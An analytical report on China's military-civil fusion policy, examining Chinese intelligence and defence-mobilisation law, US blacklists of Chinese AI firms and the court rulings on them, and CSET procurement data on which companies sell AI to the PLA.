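# Does military-civil fusion make China's major AI firms military suppliers?

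## What is military-civil fusion, and what does it oblige a company to do?

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese government's policy of integrating the country's civilian and defence sectors so that each can draw on the other's technology, people and money. It covers areas as varied as big data, infrastructure, logistics and preparation for war. Its central purpose is to help China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) match and eventually surpass the US military. American officials have cited the policy when calling Chinese technology companies, including AI developers, contributors to the Chinese military. Whether the policy supports that claim depends on what it requires of companies and how many comply.

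The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the name. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (军民结合), which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Hu Jintao introduced fusion under its present name in 2007. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy grow, whereas Xi Jinping wants to combine the two sectors into one "integrated national strategic system". Xi made fusion a national strategy and, as the U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* stresses, personally chairs the central commission in charge of it. In October 2017 the Communist Party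 added the strategy to its constitution alongside six others, including rural revitalisation.

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed fusion in AI among the main tasks of its 2017 national AI plan, and Xi has pressed the PLA to speed up "intelligentisation" (智能化), the development of AI and other new technologies for future wars. Several companies also joined a "national team" in AI, with Baidu working on autonomous vehicles, Alibaba Cloud on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. These are civilian fields, and *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, found the members' obligations ambiguous. The companies opened platforms whose tools military users can use, much as they can use tools that American institutions publish.

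Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 does not mention it. Asia Times suggests that the government has either moved to a more indirect and integrated approach or wants to remove an irritant from relations with Washington, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear and the goals unchanged, and the wording of official documents supports the second claim. The plan still calls for integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities. Xi had already used that phrase in his report to the Party Congress of October 2017, when talk of fusion was at its peak, so it was not coined as a euphemism for "fusion", although it may now serve as one. Article 4 of the National Defence Mobilisation Law, as revised in August 2026, has nearly the same words; the official text appears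 in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), on a website under the party's propaganda department.

### How the policy reaches a company

Military-civil fusion mostly reaches companies as an offer of military work. Since 2015 the authorities have built public procurement platforms where civilian firms can find and bid for contracts that once went largely by default to state-owned arms makers. McFaul and colleagues point out that a firm that performs well on a public tender may gain access to invitation-only or sole-source contracts, often with better margins than civilian sales. They add that registered military suppliers receive subsidies and some prestige.

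Local governments also provide industrial parks and development zones. Tianjin has a fusion centre for AI that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the centre has a partnership with SubBlue, a maker of underwater robots. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 funds set up since 2015 to invest in fusion-related firms, with anticipated capital of over $68.5 billion. They distrust the figure because some funds appear not to spend what they raise, some may claim more than they raised, and an unknown share of the money may flow back to the state-owned arms industry.

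A company that wants to develop or produce advanced weapons systems needs a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate and must meet secrecy requirements, but no company has to apply. At the time of the CNAS report, foreign investment, even from Hong Kong or Macau, disqualified willing companies from the necessary licences. This would exclude many of China's best-known technology firms unless officials made an exception. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty. But only some kinds of military work require the weapons certificate, so a firm without one may still sell to the army.

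None of these instruments obliges a company to do anything until it signs a contract or accepts money with conditions. The compulsory duties come from security and mobilisation law, which also binds companies that have never taken a fusion subsidy.

### How much fusion there is

Kania and Laskai judged fusion "primarily aspirational". On their account, the large state-owned defence groups hold state-approved monopolies, and Xi has almost given up trying to reform them. Private firms face red tape and can usually earn more from civilian customers. Visible work for the army could also hurt Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent commercially, since they have ambitions abroad. Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Kania and Laskai also see Xi's personal attention to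 fusion as a sign of weakness, arguing that he made it a national strategy because earlier reforms had stalled. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2020) went further and predicted that Beijing's attempt to control innovation would delay or stifle it.

The 2 per cent figure is a share of all high-tech enterprises, so it does not show whether the leading AI developers are in that 2 per cent. Even a small share could be enough for an army, which needs only some good technology companies.

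Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, made a related reply in Foreign Policy's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*. She argued that civilian organisations across China already support the military and defence apparatus, even if Chinese leaders complain that integration has a long way to go. If an incomplete strategy yields this much, she warned, a complete one could be catastrophic for the United States. Part of her evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because it rests on one unnamed former CIA official, who said that Tencent helps China's security services whenever they need it, and it concerns intelligence agencies rather than the army. But the sceptics accept that transfers happen. Writing about their own report in Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai acknowledged that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.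 The two camps disagree about how common this is and how much of it the policy explains.

Later assessments have moved somewhat closer to Weinstein's view. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US congressional commission, called fusion a consequential part of China's strategy that may have its greatest effect in new fields such as AI. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a US Marine Corps study, concluded that fusion had accelerated the PLA's modernisation. CSET's procurement data fit that view, since many companies without declared state ownership won AI contracts from the PLA, but McFaul and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the policy caused the trend.

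Some evidence from 2026 also points the other way. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes a study by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who estimated that China's drone industry, with roughly 70 per cent of world production capacity, could meet only 60 per cent of the country's wartime needs. A Beijing defence think tank attributed the shortfall mostly to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. Chinese experts were making much the same complaint years earlier, and it comes from people with no reason to understate China's strength to a foreign audience. Most likely, more private firms now sell to the army than in 2021, but the state still struggles to direct the civilian economy as a whole towards military ends.

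### Whether a company can refuse

Mike Pence, as vice-president, said that the law requires companies in China to share their technology with the military, and Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, said the same. The investor Peter Thiel attributed the obligation to China's constitution.

Kania and Laskai looked for a law that places companies under a general duty to take part in military-civil fusion and did not find one. Thiel appears to have confused the national constitution with the party's, which binds party members and only lists fusion among the strategies they should carry out. The legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but made little progress on it over the next two years. Chinese experts regard the lack of a statute as one of the obstacles to the policy, which suggests that companies were not already under such a duty.

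Of the broader laws, Western governments most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7, in a rough English translation, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" as the law provides. Under Article 14, the intelligence agencies "may require relevant organs, organizations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Article 5 includes military intelligence among those agencies, so the PLA can receive this help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

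On the broad reading, a company that receives such a request cannot refuse. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) calls the new obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The statute does not define "intelligence work" or say what help is "necessary". The NCSC (2023), the American counterintelligence centre, warned that China's security laws may also compel Chinese employees of US firms to assist. According to the Financial Times, China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, accepted that organisations must assist intelligence work, but added that China asks its companies to obey local law when they operate abroad.

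A narrower reading relies on the law's qualifications. Help is due "in accordance with the law", Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the legitimate rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 lets people report abuses. The duty also concerns intelligence, and on its face it gives the army no right to order a targeting system from an AI laboratory. A company could hand over user records under Article 14 without ever doing weapons research. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued for a narrow reading on behalf of the telecoms company Huawei, telling the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018 that Chinese authorities could not compel the company to install backdoors in its equipment. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned how independent that advice was, since the firm's managing partner was also a party official there. Huawei's materials also cited a review by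 Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review carried a disclaimer that it was not one.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, examined the Zhong Lun declaration at length and found it unconvincing. His reason, given in comments that appear in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, is that China "is a Leninist state that does not recognize any limits to government power", and that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution. If he is right, the qualifications in Article 8 protect nobody, and Article 7 matters much less, because the state could have demanded the same help without it. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* similarly describes the law as, in part, a codification of existing practice.

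Kania and Laskai agree that the party-state can get what it wants from a company in an extreme case, but they doubt that it does so routinely or that coercion could sustain the long collaboration that complex weapons need. As examples of companies resisting the state, they cite Didi, a ride-hailing firm that answered a regulator's demand for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba, which at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. These cases predate 2021 and involve civilian regulators, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a request from the army today.

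The National Defence Mobilisation Law is the more relevant statute for military production, and a stronger, revised version took effect on 1 October 2026. Article 10 requires organisations to complete in peacetime the preparatory work the law assigns them, and to carry out their mobilisation tasks once the state decides to mobilise. The legislature's standing committee normally makes that decision, but Article 14 allows the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, to act at once against a direct threat and report to the committee at the same time.

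Several provisions could apply to an AI company. Firms with military research or production tasks must keep reserves of technology, data and software and hold regular drills. After mobilisation, companies that provide those firms with data or software must serve them first. A separate chapter covers the expropriation and requisition of civilian resources, with compensation. Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reports fines and other penalties for those who refuse or deliberately delay. In peacetime, by contrast, Article 48 has the state use market mechanisms and "encourage" organisations to help build up military research and production capacity.

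Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) predicts that the revision will let Beijing mobilise civilian AI and drones short of war, partly because the law now covers threats to China's "development interests", a loosely defined term that was not among the grounds in the 2010 version. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from a Polish state think tank, says the revision significantly increases the state's ability to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly but does not revolutionise the system.

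Even on the broadest reading of all these laws, a power to compel help is not evidence that a particular company gave it. The Intelligence Law binds every company in China, from a small restaurant to Alibaba, so being subject to it does not show which companies have worked for the army. Showing that one has requires evidence particular to that company, such as a contract, a shipment or a witness.

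The power matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a company in future. A foreign hospital that stores patient records on a Chinese cloud has to consider what the company could be made to do, and the company cannot credibly promise to refuse. Article 7 also obliges those who assist intelligence work to keep it secret, so a company that had helped would issue the same denial as one that had not. Denials therefore carry little weight, and the lack of public evidence is less reassuring than it would be in a country where firms can contest such orders openly.

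### Four routes from a company to the army

In this report, a military supplier is a firm that knowingly provides goods or services to the armed forces, directly or through an affiliate or contractor. This definition is narrower than the American legal category of "military-civil fusion contributor", which can cover a company because of an affiliation or even its location. A company's work can reach the PLA in four ways, not all of which make the company a military supplier.

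A company is most clearly a military supplier when it signs a contract to sell directly to a PLA unit. This is true whether it sells a command system or office software, although the two sales would differ greatly in importance.

Selling through an affiliate or contractor counts as military supply when the company knows where the product is going. A parent whose subsidiary bids for army tenders can hardly claim not to know, nor can a developer that adapts its model for a defence contractor's military project. But a company has not knowingly supplied the military if a reseller passes its standard product on to a barracks without telling it. In practice, most of the difficulty is in establishing what a company knew, because Chinese corporate structures are opaque and public documents seldom record it.

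Military use of an open-weight model does not by itself make the developer a supplier. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without the developer's help. The developer may not know who the users are and cannot recall the copies. It may well foresee that armies will use the model, but that is not the same as providing them a service. If the developer customises the model for a military unit, hosts it for the unit or gives the unit technical support, it becomes a supplier by direct sale or something close to it.

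Compelled assistance counts once the company has given it, because the definition requires the company to act knowingly but not willingly. If an engineer builds something for the PLA under orders, the employer is still a supplier. Help to a civilian intelligence agency counts only if the company knows that it is for the armed forces. Seizure does not count. If the army requisitions a company's servers and runs them with its own people, the company has not provided a service.

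## What has the US government accused these firms of, and have its claims held up in court?

The US government has placed Chinese AI companies on three lists, each kept by a different department for a different purpose. An entry on any of them is not necessarily a finding that the company works for the army. The published reasons for listing SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent do not include a sale to the PLA.

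### Export and investment restrictions

The Commerce Department can put an organisation on its Entity List when specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is acting, or is likely to act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Exporters then need a licence to send it goods and technology that fall under US export controls. Many kinds of conduct could meet this test, so readers need the stated ground for an entry to know what the organisation is accused of.

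In October 2019 the department listed SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, along with other surveillance companies and police bodies. It accused them of taking part in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It did not accuse them of supplying the army, or base the listing on the military contracts iFlytek has won. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision and that about 1 per cent of its 2018 revenue came from Xinjiang. This response addressed the accusation but does not show whether Megvii had military customers.

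Zhipu's listing in January 2025 does concern the military. The department said that Zhipu, which develops large language models, and its subsidiaries advance China's military modernisation through advanced AI research, but it did not name a contract, a PLA unit or a product. Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, but did not say whether it had done any work for the armed forces. Two months later the department went further with other organisations, saying that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, was developing large models for defence purposes, and that subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur had contributed to supercomputers for the Chinese military. The accusation against Inspur is much closer to military supply than the one against Zhipu.

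The Treasury's list of "Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies", known as the NS-CMIC list, bars Americans from dealing in the publicly traded securities of the companies on it. Despite its name, the list covers companies that work in either defence or surveillance technology. The Treasury added SenseTime in December 2021 because one of its subsidiaries worked in surveillance. It said the subsidiary had developed facial recognition that could identify a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. Within a week, it added three other facial-recognition companies, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, also for surveillance.

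SenseTime was then about to sell shares in Hong Kong. It postponed the offering, relaunched it without American investors and still raised about $740 million, close to its original target. The company called the accusations unfounded and said they reflected a misperception of its business. The Treasury had accused it of surveillance, so this denial too has little bearing on military sales.

### The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies"

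Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an older provision, Section 1237, let the president use emergency economic powers against such companies and became a foundation for the Treasury's investment ban. Section 1260H itself only requires publication, but Congress has since attached penalties to it. The Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties either. In *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), Cleary Trade Watch expected the direct ban to have limited immediate effect, given the kind of companies on the list.

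A company can qualify in two ways. The first originally covered companies that were owned or controlled by the PLA or a body under the Central Military Commission, or that acted as an agent of either. In December 2024 Congress added companies "affiliated with" such bodies. It also extended the provision to several civilian or partly civilian bodies, including SASAC, which holds and supervises state-owned companies; MIIT, the industry and technology ministry; and SASTIND, which oversees defence science and technology. The law defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association", so a company can now qualify even if the state neither owns nor directs it.

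The other way to qualify is as a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Affiliation with MIIT was already a ground for this in 2021. The 2024 amendments added affiliation with SASAC or the PLA, and receipt of certain state awards. They also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company.

The Pentagon released a new list on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it about an hour later. An almost identical one followed in June, the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It gives these reasons for the best-known AI companies:

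| Company | Link to a state body | Why the Pentagon calls it a fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| SenseTime | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | Not called one |
| CloudWalk | Indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with it | "Little Giant" award |
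| Yitu | Indirect ownership by SASAC; indirect affiliation with SASAC, MIIT, SASTIND and the PLA | Not called one |
| Huawei | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; direct affiliation with MIIT | Not called one |

These are weak reasons for calling a company military. SASAC's holdings include phone networks and an oil company as well as arms makers, and MIIT regulates the whole technology industry in addition to its defence duties. The Pentagon does not explain in the notice how Alibaba is associated with either body. "Little Giant" is a state award for specialised smaller firms, and thousands of companies hold it.

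The Pentagon makes more specific claims about other companies in the same notice, stating that the shipping group COSCO "officially acts on behalf of the PLA" and that Geosun, a navigation company in Wuhan, received a military production licence. It makes no such statement about the AI companies in the table. Tencent's entry comes close because it names the army, but it doesn't specify whether the link is a contract, a research project or a shared investor.

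DeepSeek, iFlytek and Zhipu are not in the notice, although members of Congress have asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek. Neither is Megvii, which the Pentagon listed in January 2024 and removed a year later. Not being on the list is poor evidence that a company has no military customers, because the law covers only companies that operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States.

The companies' denials only partly answer these reasons. Tencent first appeared in January 2025, on a list published without reasons. The company called its inclusion a mistake and said that it was "not a military company or supplier". Tencent thus denied selling to the army, but its statement does not rule out an indirect affiliation, which a research partnership might create.

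Alibaba has denied any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology rather than defence or intelligence, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The denial of ties is broad, but the description of the products does not rule out military use, since an army can use a cloud service designed for shops. Baidu also strongly rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The Pentagon's published reason for calling Baidu a contributor is an association with MIIT, which rejecting the label does not specifically deny.

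### The White House memo on Alibaba

The most serious accusation against Alibaba came from a White House memo, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, and not from any of the three lists. The memo alleged that the company provided technical support for PLA operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese authorities and the army access to AI services and to customer data, including IP addresses and payment records. The memo also alleged that employees had passed on knowledge of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about.

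If this is true, Alibaba is a military supplier, but the public has very little evidence to check it against. The newspaper said it could not independently verify the claims, and the report included no contract, technical record or named witness. Alibaba called the claims completely false and suggested that their source wanted to undermine a trade deal between Washington and Beijing. The secrecy duty in the Intelligence Law limits how much this denial can prove.

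When the Pentagon listed Alibaba seven months later, it did not repeat any of these claims in its published reason. It may have kept them for the classified version of the list, thought them too weak, or thought them unnecessary, since affiliation was enough for a listing.

### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether a major Chinese AI company belongs on the Pentagon's list. The cases that have gone furthest concern a drone maker, a laser sensor maker and a pharmaceutical services company, but they test the same law and some of the same reasoning.

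On 14 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's finding that the drone maker DJI was knowingly receiving state assistance through China's military planning apparatus (Judge Garcia, 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). The Pentagon's evidence was that a planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks such centres enjoy. DJI objected that the article did not show that it was receiving them, but the court found the Pentagon's inference reasonable. Judges reviewing such a decision ask only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate, which is not a high bar.

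The Pentagon had also found that DJI "contributes" to the Chinese defence industry. In the public version of its report, it redacted everything in the section on this finding except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, relying on arguments the Pentagon made in court and on facts from other parts of the report. Garcia held that this was an error, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. The case went back to the trial court, which may now examine the classified reasons.

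The only reason the Pentagon's notice gives for calling Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime contributors is that they are affiliated with MIIT. That reason is incomplete if the law also requires proof that a company contributes something to the defence industry. In DJI's case, the D.C. Circuit assumed that the law requires this because both sides agreed that it does, but the court did not decide the point.

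In a case brought by the sensor maker Hesai, a trial judge had earlier held that contribution is a separate requirement, but he still ruled for the Pentagon. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), the evidence he relied on included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company founded to supply electronics to the military. The contribution requirement is therefore not necessarily hard to meet.

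On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling on other grounds. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it, because a listing damages the company's reputation and excludes it from some government contracts. DJI had lost a similar argument four days earlier because it claimed instead that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, when by its own account it was still the market leader. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure. It did not decide whether the Pentagon had misread the statute, as Hesai argued, so the opinion gives no guidance on what counts as affiliation.

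WuXi AppTec, the pharmaceutical services company, obtained a closer examination of the evidence behind a June 2026 entry. The Pentagon had given three reasons for listing it, and in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg found fault with all of them:

- **Ownership by SASAC.** The Pentagon said that a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of WuXi through an investment fund. Its sources in fact said that WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of the fund.
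- **Affiliation with SASTIND.** The Pentagon said that WuXi had conducted studies in partnership with universities under SASTIND's supervision. Its source listed WuXi only as a third-party laboratory. By the same reasoning, Boasberg observed, the University of Michigan might be a Chinese military company, since it had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities.
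- **Affiliation with the PLA.** This rested on one drug study at a PLA hospital, for which the Danish company Novo Nordisk was the applicant and WuXi's subsidiary again appeared as a third-party laboratory.

On 7 August, Boasberg found that WuXi was likely to show its listing was arbitrary, and temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing it. The Pentagon removed the company from the list in November, though Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) notes that the Pentagon reserved the right to list WuXi again on other grounds. The smartphone maker Xiaomi had won a similar injunction in March 2021 against its listing under the older Section 1237.

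These mistakes were particular to WuXi, and the evidence against Alibaba or Tencent may be better. But Boasberg also doubted whether the law covers "indirect affiliation" at all, though he did not need to decide the question. He read "directly or indirectly" as applying to ownership and control, while affiliation is defined separately as a close association. If other judges agree with him, Tencent would have the strongest case of the companies in the table, because an indirect affiliation is the only reason the Pentagon has published for listing it. Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime would still have to answer the claim about MIIT.

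Alibaba sued in June 2026, arguing among other things that its listing was unconstitutionally vague and that it had not received due process. Its only victory so far concerns a separate law that bars the Pentagon from contracting with any company whose lobbyists also represent a listed firm. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of its lobbyists in Washington, according to a source who spoke to Baptista and Chen. On 26 October a federal judge in California ordered the government not to enforce the ban in Alibaba's case. Dow Jones' *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026) reports that the company remains on the list and that the court will decide on its removal separately. The D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a court in California, but the Hesai ruling should help Alibaba if the Pentagon gave it no chance to respond before June.

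None of these rulings found that a company has no military ties. The judges asked whether the Pentagon had followed a fair procedure and given reasons that its evidence could support, and a company can win on either point while selling to the army. A win for the Pentagon would not prove a sale either, because the law does not require the Pentagon to show one.

### The case for a broad test

Supporters of a broad test can argue that the list was meant to cover more than arms dealers. Congress widened an earlier version of the law in 2004 because it thought the definition missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization". A company can help an army modernise through joint research, standards or shared laboratories long before it signs a contract. The Pentagon also has good reason to be cautious about buying from companies bound by the Intelligence Law. It can reasonably treat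 a close association with the defence bureaucracy as a warning sign, because the harm could be done before any contract is published.

In Hesai's case, the Pentagon also argued that companies with advance notice might spin off assets or conceal their ownership. The court replied that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do this. The argument is stronger for a private company that does not yet know it is under review.

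The list may rest on classified evidence, which is the strongest reason not to dismiss it. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress a classified version as well as the public one, and since 2024 it has expressly allowed the government to show secret evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. The published line about Alibaba may therefore leave out evidence that would expose an informant or an intercepted message. Courts also give the executive wide latitude on national security, partly because judges are poorly placed to assess such evidence.

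That is a fair reason for Pentagon buyers to avoid a company while the evidence stays secret, but a much weaker reason for anyone else to conclude that the company supplies the PLA. The errors in WuXi's case came to light only because the company sued and could read part of the record. Nobody outside the government can check a classified file that way. A broad test also makes the label less informative, because under the current law "Chinese military company" can describe a builder of fighter aircraft or a search engine with an unexplained link to a ministry.

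## Which companies sell AI to the Chinese military?

Military purchasing records are better evidence of who sells AI to the Chinese military than the American lists are, because contract award notices name the seller. State-owned arms makers that have long supplied the PLA receive most of the recorded money, but most of the sellers are small technology companies little known outside China. Among the well-known AI companies, iFlytek has the clearest connection to these contracts, through a former subsidiary.

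### How CSET built its data

The largest public study of award notices, which McFaul and colleagues published at CSET in September 2025, covers 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was usually the PLA and occasionally a state-owned arms maker.

The researchers searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "machine translation" and "swarm". They then checked each project title against longer keyword lists and separately used an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to classify whether the purchase fitted their definition of AI-related. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The same model extracted the winner, the other bidders and the price from each notice, and the researchers checked some of its output by hand.

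The definition of AI used to select the notices is broad. It covers anything that may involve AI systems, hardware that could run them, or the collection and processing of data, so the notices include drone simulators and virtual-reality platforms as well as language models. Some of the companies that won contracts are AI companies only in a loose sense.

1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary's website named one. They grouped organisations by how they described themselves. Companies that reported state ownership counted as state-owned enterprises, universities and laboratories as research institutions, and all remaining companies as "nontraditional vendors". The researchers think many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties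 to the state, so the term does not simply mean "private company".

### Many small sellers, a few large ones

Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. They did much less well in money:

| Group | Organisations | Recorded value | Share of value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
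| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Over two years, this comes to about $6 million per state-owned enterprise and $415,000 per vendor. These figures exclude contracts without a published price, which are about a fifth of those won by companies and over a third of those won by research institutions.

Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned firm. One of its institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1 million contract for a big-data system, equal to a twentieth of the total recorded value of contracts won by all 243 vendors. Research institutes inside state-owned enterprises won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million,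 more than the vendors' recorded total.

The study found that the vast majority of the vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions. The American lists match the purchasing records poorly, since most of the smaller companies that demonstrably sell to the PLA are not sanctioned. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) took the study as evidence of "weaponized AI startups" and concluded that China was tricking consumers around the world into buying products that strengthen its army. The study does not support that conclusion, because the absence of sanctions does not show that anyone deceived their customers.

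The vendors' 26 per cent share applies only to repeat winners. The other 1,222 organisations won one contract each, and together they account for about two-fifths of all the notices and close to $150 million in recorded value. CSET did not sort them by ownership. If most are small private firms, the vendors' overall share is higher, but nobody has published the figures.

The vendors' founding dates do not settle whether military-civil fusion produced this pattern. Of the 243 vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was turning fusion into a national strategy, but China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly then. A company might have started by selling drones to surveyors and begun selling to the army later. The army seems willing to buy from such firms. Vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which the notices record them as bidders, almost the same rate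 as state-owned enterprises. However, the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so the real success rates are lower and may differ more between the two groups.

### What the smaller companies sell

Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and at least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. Their contracts are often for one specific tool.

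PIESAT, which is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, works with satellite images and sells software that recognises targets automatically. Its contracts included one for a big-data analysis and AI system ($572,622) and another for a simulator to train drone operators ($222,111). JOUAV, a Sichuan drone maker also listed in Shanghai, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. It says it has customers in 40 countries. Magicode, a much less prominent Beijing company with three contracts, advertises that several branches of the PLA use its combat simulations for training and war games.

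All three companies won the contracts in their own names, so they are military suppliers, though not necessarily important ones. A drone simulator, for example, may save some training time, but an army could buy one elsewhere.

Sichuan Tengden sold the TB-001, a combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles and has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector selling the PLA a complete military system. But Tengden does have ties to the state. Its founder had been deputy director of a state-owned institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. CSET still counts it as a nontraditional vendor because it does not describe itself as state-owned.

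### iFlytek and its former subsidiary

iFlytek Digital won 20 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than any other nontraditional vendor. One was for a speech processing and translation system and another for software to support decision-making. The company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-recognition firm, until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, and according to McFaul and colleagues the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives.

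Because iFlytek Digital does not name a parent company, CSET counts it as a separate company with close ties to iFlytek. Defense One dropped this distinction and named iFlytek itself as a vendor.

iFlytek's sale of the business to its own executives may mean that its shareholders earn nothing from the army contracts, but it does little to separate iFlytek from the work. The executives almost certainly know that the business sells to the PLA. Because the business developed inside iFlytek, its speech system probably uses iFlytek's technology. If the executives do know and the system does use that technology, iFlytek knowingly supplies the military through an affiliate.

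That conclusion is only likely. The ownership evidence dates from May 2021, more than a year and a half before the earliest contracts in the data, and the executives may have sold their interest since then. CSET also does not document a technology licence, shared engineers or payments between the two companies. A current shareholder register and a licensing agreement would settle most of the question.

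iFlytek is not known to have publicly denied these contracts. Its silence is not an admission, but it leaves the company in a different position from Alibaba and Tencent, which have denied military work and do not have a comparable published record against them.

### The other well-known AI companies

McFaul and colleagues do not mention SenseTime, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu or Megvii in their discussion of the results. They did not publish the names of all 338 repeat winners, so one of these companies could still have won a few contracts. Each won fewer than 20, counting subsidiaries that name it as their parent, because iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more. Only five repeat winners had headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

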